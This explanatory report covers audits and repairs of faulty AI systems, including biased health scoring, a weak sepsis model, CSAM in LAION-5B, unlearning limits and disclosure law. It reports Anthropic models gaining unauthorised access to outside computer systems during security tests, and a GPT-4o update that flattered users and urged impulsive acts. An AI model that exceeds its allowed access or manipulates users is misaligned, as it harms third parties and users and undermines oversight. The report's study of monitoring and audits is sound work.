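In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that a widely used US algorithm understated how ill Black patients were. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill.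 Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%.

The researchers had the inputs, scores and later health records of almost 50,000 patients at one hospital, and knew the algorithm's target was cost. Black-box tests could easily have missed the fault. The algorithm did not use race, so two invented patients who differed only in race would have received the same score. The weights would have shown how the algorithm predicted costs, which it did fairly well, but the fault became visible only when someone compared the scores with a measure of illness. Without knowing the target, the researchers could still have measured the gap, but would have had to guess at its cause. The earliest scores in their data were from 2013, so the fault was about six years old when the paper appeared, and perhaps older.

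The sepsis model that Wong, Otles and colleagues tested had the simpler problem of not working very well. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold the proprietary model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), the researchers checked its scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found a 63% chance that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

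At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the model ranked patients poorly by risk.

The researchers discovered this using the model's scores, which the hospital already had, and a careful record of which patients developed sepsis and when. They didn't need Epic's weights or training data. Public documents would have misled them because the developer's own figures were misleading. The hospital's data began in December 2018 and the paper came out in June 2021, so the weakness had gone unreported for at least two and a half years. Any of the hundreds of other customers could in principle have run the same test, but labeling tens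 of thousands of hospital stays takes a lot of work, and a busy hospital has little reason to do it if it trusts the developer's claims.

Access to training data allowed a researcher to find suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. A German non-profit published the list in March 2022, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, by Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported 3,226 suspected items in the list. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel found the suspected items by using codes computed from the files to compare the entries with databases of known illegal images.

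An auditor could not have produced this list by querying an image generator or inspecting its weights. An ordinary spot check of the data would also have been unlikely to find the material. If 3,226 was the true total, a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had about a one in 180 chance of including even one. The material had been in a publicly downloadable dataset for 21 months before someone ran the right check. Open data allows this kind of inspection, but someone still needs the tools, the legal protection and the idea to do it.

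### What internal records add

Outside auditors seldom see a developer's internal records. Two 2026 reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, give some idea of how seeing those records can change an audit.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards, but they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public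 one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers became more doubtful after reading a fuller version of a document, without any new access to the model. A reader of the public report could not have known that the omitted examples gave reason for more doubt. This is only one case, and the review was fairly light. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But where developers hold a veto, the public can't tell how many reviews were never published.

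METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had more access and slightly better terms. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but the reviewers could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

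Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal a fault before the outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

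The company that held the logs did not notice that incident for about seven months. Querying the model would not have revealed it, because it was an event rather than a lasting property of the model. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Why counts of known faults can mislead

Suppose the letting agency is choosing between two suppliers and looks up the known faults of each model. One supplier publishes its weights, data and test results, and researchers have reported 12 faults. The other publishes almost nothing, and its model has six. It would be natural to choose the second supplier. But the number of known faults depends on two things:

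known faults = actual faults × share that someone has found and reported

If people have found 12 faults in an open model and these are 60% of the total, the model has 20 faults. If they have found 6 in a closed model and these are 15% of the total, it has 40. The closed model then has twice as many faults as the open one, but half as many known faults.

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias. Outsiders could count illegal images in LAION-5B because they could download its list of image links. They can't do the same for an image generator whose developer keeps its training data secret. The absence of a scandal about that data is therefore very weak evidence that it contains no illegal images, and developers who notice this have a reason to publish less.

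Wide use also attracts scrutiny. The sepsis model was proprietary, and researchers tested it partly because many hospitals used it. A popular closed model can therefore have more known faults than an obscure open one that nobody has examined, so the agency can't correct for the bias by adding a few faults to every closed system's count.

The three cases above have the same bias, because they are famous for the faults that were found. Each shows that a certain kind of access helped find a certain fault, but not how often auditors with that access find nothing, or how many similar faults remain in systems that no outsider can check. For the same reason, the difference between 21 months for LAION-5B and six years for the health-care algorithm doesn't show that faults are found sooner in open systems.

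It is sometimes possible to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose two auditors examine the same model independently. One finds ten faults and the other finds eight, four of which are on both lists. The second auditor caught four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If that is its usual rate, its eight faults are 40% of the total, so there are about 20:

total faults ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = (10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

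Together the two auditors found 14 of an estimated 20 faults, which leaves about six to find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the auditors don't share blind spots. If both auditors had only black-box access, and another 20 faults could be found only in the training data, the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 40.

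Planting faults is another way to estimate an auditor's detection rate. If the supplier secretly adds ten faults to a copy of the model and the auditor finds three, the auditor probably finds about 30% of the real ones. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which is also the main doubt about *AuditBench* and the other experiments with hidden behaviours. Even a rough detection rate is useful, though, because a clean audit is weak evidence without one.

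Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 35.5% of faults, the rate for ordinary chat in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 14%. If it catches 58%, the rate for the best tool, the chance falls to about 10%. If it catches 22.2%, the average for the models that were hardest to audit, the chance falls only to about 16%. For a model with no known faults and no outside audits, the chance is still 20%. The agency should therefore ask each supplier who has examined its model, for how long and with what access, and use the answers to interpret the number of known faults.

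## How does weak control hinder the correction of harm?

An organisation with weak control over an AI system can usually stop using it or work around a fault, but has to rely on someone else to fix the fault. OpenAI, which controls its own models, withdrew a faulty update within five days of starting to release it. In Arkansas, errors in a state agency's care-allocation software came to light only after disabled people sued. Even developers can't reliably remove particular data from a finished language model without retraining it, and they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

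### Six repairs, from quickest to slowest

| Repair | Control it needs | Who usually has that control |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | Authority to stop using it, and another way to do the work | The deployer |
| Restore an earlier version | A saved copy of that version and the ability to run it | The host, or a deployer that runs its own copy |
| Filter the outputs | The ability to check or block outputs before anyone acts on them | The deployer, the host or both |
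| Change a threshold | Access to the scores and to the cut-off for decisions | The deployer, unless the supplier sends only a yes or no |
| Fine-tune the model | The weights or a host's fine-tuning service, plus good examples | The developer, and some deployers |
| Remove or correct data and retrain | The training data, the training code and enough computing power | The developer |

The order is approximate. Anyone with access to a threshold can change it in a minute, but choosing a good value takes testing. A small model may take only an afternoon to retrain.

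Suppose the letting agency accepts applicants who score 60 or more. In the earlier example, someone with five years in her job scored 70 with a previous landlord and 50 without one, so she is refused the flat because of the empty-box rule. The agency could lower the pass mark to 50, but it would then also accept people whose scores of 55 were justified. A more precise fix would be a filter that sends every refusal with an empty landlord box to a clerk. The agency could use this filter even with a rented model, as long as it knew about the rule.

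The filter would leave the fault in the model but could prevent most of the harm. In the earlier illustration, applicants to the letting chain lost $2,000 a day. If the chain does nothing until a retrained model arrives after 60 days, applicants lose $120,000. If it adds a filter on the first day that prevents three-quarters of the harm, but never gets the retrained model, applicants lose $45,000 over 90 days. With both the filter and the retrained model, they lose $30,000.

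### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively eager to please. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company did:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Began releasing the update |
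| 25 April | Finished the release and started monitoring how people used it |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI could change the instructions quickly because this required no training. Restoring the old version took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

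OpenAI could restore the old version before it fully understood the fault. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more flattering. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. If OpenAI had needed to confirm this and retrain the model before acting, users would have had the faulty version for much longer.

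Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and a small group of users seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release.

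A company whose staff used ChatGPT couldn't restore the version of the model from before the update. It could only ask the model to be blunt, choose another model or stop using the service. It also had little warning, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and its release notes gave too little detail. A company that had built its own product on a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o should have avoided the problem, because the update changed the model in ChatGPT.

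### A state agency that couldn't explain its own system

In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and frail elderly residents would get under a state programme. Nurses had previously decided this using their own judgement. About 8,800 people were in the programme, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

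The algorithm was simple compared with a neural network. It fitted on about 20 printed pages and used about 60 facts about a person to choose a category, which determined the person's hours. But a non-profit group of researchers had designed it and an outside company had written the software, and the department's nurses could tell people only that the computer had made the decision.

During a federal lawsuit, a lawyer for the beneficiaries asked one of the designers to work out a plaintiff's category himself. The state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software company had installed a version that did not account for diabetes, which reduced the hours of about 19% of beneficiaries. The designer disputed that this was an error, since New York used the same version. The company accepted responsibility for a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy, which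 gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

Individual appeals were a poor way to find these faults. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. To win on the substance, someone might have had to find a coding mistake that the department had missed.

Seven beneficiaries brought another case in a state court in January 2017. The following month, the judge barred the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours. In May 2018, more than two years after the system began, he barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule authorising the system. He ruled this way because the department had given the public inadequate notice of the change, so the ruling did not depend on the coding mistakes.

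The department said it could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that an official had told the state's Medicaid director this was not an option, though the beneficiaries' lawyers disagreed. Federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the department would use an objective tool. The department could stop running the software at any time, but it had no replacement it considered acceptable. A deployer that plans to switch a system off in an emergency should check beforehand that its fallback is lawful.

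### Retraining the health-care algorithm

The developer of the US health-care algorithm had the data and tools to correct its fault once outsiders pointed it out. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company after finding that the algorithm's cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. The company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores.

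The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed what the model predicted, from cost alone to an index that combined cost and health. In a test on the company's data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper appeared in 2019, the researchers were still working with the company on a better version, which they hoped to include in a future release.

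A hospital that received only the scores could not have made this change to the model. Its doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol in the extra-care programme, but this corrected little of the bias. At the hospital in the original research, 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. The doctors' decisions therefore produced less than a tenth of the increase over random selection that a different prediction target would have produced.

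### Cleaning a dataset does not clean its models

LAION-5B is a list of links to captioned images. Its publisher took it down the same day researchers reported suspected child sexual abuse material in it. Eight months later, in August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version with 2,236 suspect links removed. Many of these links were probably already dead.

LAION repaired the dataset using hashes of the original images, which it had computed in 2023 to stop anyone from inserting false images. It could compare these hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images without opening any of the links. Without the hashes, it would have needed another way to identify the illegal images.

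LAION could clean only its own copy. People who had downloaded the old list had to compare it with the new one and delete the entries that LAION had removed. When the problem first emerged, Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory was advising anyone who had built a dataset from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned.

The models trained on the old data also remained available. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel, who found the material, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION released its cleaned list.

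### Can a model forget?

Machine unlearning attempts to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls the data to remove the "forget data" and the rest the "retain data". Exact unlearning must produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget data, and the surest way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch on the retain data alone.

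A developer that plans for exact removal can do it with less computation. For example, it could divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. To remove one person's record, it would need to retrain only one of the ten models. But each model would learn from less data, so the system might be less accurate, and the developer would need to know which part held the record.

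Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple version trains it further to minimise

total = loss on retain data − w × loss on forget data

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the data. Minimising the total keeps the model predicting the retain data well and makes it worse at predicting the forget data. The developer chooses the weight w. If w is too small, the model keeps what it learned from the forget data, and if w is too large, the model can lose useful abilities as well.

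Testers first check whether the model still answers questions about the data it was meant to forget and whether it still performs well on everything else. They may then try prompts designed to draw the information out. A harder test is to retrain the model on a small amount of data and check whether the forgotten information returns. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 1,000 unrelated facts, and a tester retrains it on 200 of them. If the model can then answer questions about the other 800, those facts must still have been in its weights, because the retraining did not supply them.

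Current unlearning methods hold up badly when a model is retrained. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Deeb and Roger that retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge, and concludes that the methods had only hidden it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, describes one explanation, which is that a common method leaves the model in a state where small changes to its weights can reverse the forgetting. Researchers are trying to prevent this by simulating the most damaging small change during unlearning and training the model to withstand it.

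Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems. It finds that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

The risk that knowledge hidden in a model will resurface depends on who can change the model. If a host doesn't let customers fine-tune it, the knowledge may stay hidden, though a clever prompt could still reveal some of it. With open weights, anyone can retrain the model, and a deployer might bring a fault back by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose. In either case, someone who has asked a company to delete her data may reasonably object if the company only hides it.

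The model learned the empty-box rule because a filter had removed most of the first-time renters who paid, so the developer needs to put those applicants back and retrain. Unlearning would be the wrong repair here too. If the developer made the model forget the 1,000 who did not pay, only the 500 who paid would remain, and the model might learn that an empty box is a sign of reliability.

### Orders to delete whole models

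A regulator can avoid the uncertainty of unlearning by ordering a company to delete the entire model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first did this in 2019 in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected Facebook users' data. The order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

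In 2021, the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models it had developed from its users' photos and videos. According to Mintz, the company had 90 days to destroy the models.

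Margot Kaminski, in a 2025 review for the law site Jotwell, lists five more such orders between 2022 and 2024. She also discusses Daniel Wilf-Townsend's objection to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company can lose a whole model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful. He would consider how much of the model's value came from that data, how culpable the company was and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski replies that the data's share of the value would be difficult to work out, and that one advantage of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on the harm.

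Christina Lee argues that deletion may hurt the wrong people. One company may misuse data while many others build products on the resulting model. If the letting agency were one of them, it could lose its scoring system within months because its supplier misused data. Lee also distinguishes punishing the misuse of data from recalling a product that harms people in use. A recall can start with a warning or a small repair, which seems better for most faults in a widely used model. Deletion makes more sense when the data was central to the model and the company can afford to replace it, as with a face-recognition model trained on one app's photos.

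The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. That same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of giving users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

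According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photos and any models trained on them, about 12 years after it received the photos. The company did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. A company can comply with a deletion order only if it knows which of its models used the data, so poor provenance records can leave an affected model in use even after everyone has agreed to delete it.

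### Open weights can't be recalled

Deleting a model also doesn't remove the copies that other people hold. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, it and hundreds of models derived from it were still on another site, Civitai, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. People may also work to keep a model available. In 2025, 404 Media reported that after Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, users downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

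Open weights give a deployer more power to repair its own copy of a model, but the developer can't repair the copies that others run. Suppose 1,000 letting agencies use the same scoring model, and the developer removes the empty-box rule in a new version. If the developer hosts the model, it can move all 1,000 agencies to the new version overnight. If each agency runs its own copy and only 600 install the new version, the other 400 will keep turning away first-time renters.

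A company that hosts a model can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users within two days, whether or not they wanted it. With downloaded weights, each agency could have tested the update first and kept the old version if it found a problem. Open weights are probably the better choice for an agency with the staff to do this, but an agency that wouldn't maintain the model after installing it may be safer with a good host.

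A developer can reduce the recall problem by keeping a list of who has downloaded its model. LAION now requires people to state their affiliation before downloading its cleaned dataset, which should make it easier to warn them about new problems. The list would not include anyone who got a copy from someone else, so an agency that runs an open model should get it from the original developer and check regularly for reported faults.

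## What disclosure and access can deployers, regulators and affected people demand?

As of December 2026, regulators can demand much more information about AI systems than deployers or affected people can. The European Commission can make developers of general-purpose models (the AI Act's term for foundation models) hand over documents and let it test the models. People in the EU can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them, even if the company says its method is a trade secret. Private deployers have the fewest rights. The EU has postponed the rules that would help them most, so they must get most of what they need through contracts.

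| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers and regulators | Instructions, logs and technical documentation | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission and companies that build on the model | Documentation of the model | In force |
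| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The public | A summary of the training data | In force, but developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU data-protection law | The person affected | An explanation of an automated decision | In force |
| California, AB 2013 | The public | A summary of the training data | In force, but under challenge in court |
| California, SB 53 | The public and the state | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In force |
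| US consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | In use against Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal departments | Copies of the software and the right to test it | In force |

### Deployers in the EU have to wait

The AI Act's strictest documentation rules are for "high-risk" systems. Their developers will have to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks and explain how staff can oversee it. The system will have to keep automatic logs, which would help a deployer trace a fault. Developers must also write detailed technical documentation, which they have to show to regulators but don't have to show to deployers.

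These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

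The letting agency can't be sure that the duties will ever cover its model. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses, but not housing. A score for how likely someone is to pay the rent looks a lot like a credit assessment, but the developer is the first to judge whether it counts as one. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer that decides its system is not high-risk will still have to register it in an EU database, where the agency can look for it.

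The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers must document a model's abilities and limits for companies that build systems on it, though most open-source models are exempt. The agency can ask for this documentation if it builds a scoring system on a large language model, but if it buys a finished product, only its supplier can. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes a new channel for companies that build on a model to complain to the EU's AI Office about inadequate documentation.

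### Canada's government keeps a copy

Canadian federal departments have stronger rights than most private deployers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that uses proprietary software in a decision system must ensure that the supplier delivers every released version. The government also keeps the right to test the system when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. It can bring in outside reviewers, but must protect the supplier's information from unauthorised disclosure.

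These rights cover "software components", but the directive does not specify whether that includes a model's weights or training data. A department could therefore have the program that runs a model but not the records that would explain a fault. It would also struggle to get a copy of a model that the supplier runs only on its own servers.

A private deployer would have to negotiate similar rights, and should probably ask for more. For example, the letting agency needs to be able to test its model at any time, because it may have no reason to open an investigation until a test reveals a fault.

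| Contract term | What the agency could ask for | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | A copy of each version, or a fixed hosted version for at least a year | Reproduce old scores and roll back an update |
| Testing | Permission to submit made-up applications at any time | Find faults such as the empty-box rule |
| Outside audit | Access for an auditor, under a confidentiality agreement, to the weights, training records and internal tests | Investigate faults that its own tests can't reveal |
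| Data records | The number of first-time renters before and after each filter | Check whether the data represents its applicants |
| Reasons | The main reasons for each score, and what would have changed it | Answer applicants who ask for an explanation |
| Logs | The inputs, score and model version for every application | Find everyone a fault has affected |
| Notice | Warning before each update, and within days of the supplier discovering a serious fault | Test the update, or switch to clerks |
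| Repair | A deadline for repairs, and the right to leave without penalty if the supplier misses it | Limit how long a fault lasts |

If the supplier builds its product on another company's model, it needs similar terms in its own contract with that company, because it can't grant rights it doesn't have.

A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get all this, but it could share the cost with others. Suppose an audit costs $60,000 and each agency pays the supplier $10,000 a year. No single agency would pay for the audit, but 20 agencies could split it for $3,000 each. The supplier would also have more reason to cooperate with customers who together bring in $200,000 a year.

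### What regulators can demand

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model and demand access to it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU, usually after a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments.

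The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving false or incomplete answers. Developers therefore have more reason to be accurate when answering the Commission than when volunteering information for a disclosure score.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. Cornelißen reports that most of them were not already in informal contact with the office, and that the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

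Staffing may limit how much the Commission can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each developer that received a request. National regulators will do much of the work on high-risk systems, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about it, according to 高.

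In the US, the FTC can get documents and testimony through civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

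A deployer may learn nothing from an FTC investigation into AI-related products and services. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* describes these investigations as non-public, so the documents may stay with the FTC unless it brings a case.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic and xAI both published their plans in December 2025. Outsiders can hold a company to its published plan, but this would do little for the letting agency, because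 the law addresses catastrophic risks rather than errors such as wrongly refusing a tenant.

### A €10 phone contract and a trade secret

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how this right applies when a company claims the logic is secret.

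A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade-secret law protected it from having to disclose more.

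In 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and the woman went back to court. An expert told the new court that she needed to see her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, to check whether the explanation was true.

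The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a copy of the formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company also could not avoid the duty by saying its system was complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

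A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

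Under this approach, the letting agency could tell a refused applicant that she scored 50, that the pass mark is 60, and that she would have scored 70 if she had named a previous landlord. This would show her the empty-box rule without revealing the formula. Telling her that the agency "considers rental and employment history" would be as unhelpful as "equal weighting".

The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, so the agency might argue that its clerks make the decisions. That argument is weaker if the clerks accept nearly every score. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision with help from a high-risk system, but that right will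 probably do little until the high-risk rules apply.

The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the Court's answer, and the Austrian court still had to decide the case after that. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should submit their trade secrets, and more work for the authorities that have to examine them. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 contract this far, but a company that has to explain one refusal may have to explain many others in the same way.

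### Public summaries of training data

Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). Developers that train a released model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

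The summaries don't have to be very precise. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, call for them to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing whether copyright holders get enough information and may propose a new law in early 2027.

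California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether and why they cleaned it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

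Companies have complied by describing their data in broad terms. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A letting agency could not tell from this summary whether a model was trained on data about tenants from a year of heavy job losses.

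### What the summaries leave out

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the data is there or how anyone could contest it. For example, AI companies run programs that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how these programs find pages or choose which to collect first. Orr cites research in which such choices led programs to collect too many older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions.

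He also argues that documentation written afterwards makes the work look tidier than it was. People build datasets through trial and error, and their judgement calls affect everything that follows. A summary that presents the work as orderly steps hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

"We removed applications with no recorded outcome" accurately describes the filter behind the empty-box rule, and it sounds sensible. If the developer had also written down why it removed them, a reader might have challenged the decision.

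But Orr may underrate plain facts. A count of the first-time renters removed would have exposed the problem, even with no reasons given. Counts are also easier for an auditor to check than reasons, which a company can make up later. AB 2013 already covers a little of what Orr wants because it requires developers to say why they cleaned their data, though a company can comply with a sentence about improving quality. A better rule would require both the counts and a record of major decisions, written when they are made.

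### The case for secrecy

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It says the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish the summary, and takes its property by revealing trade secrets.

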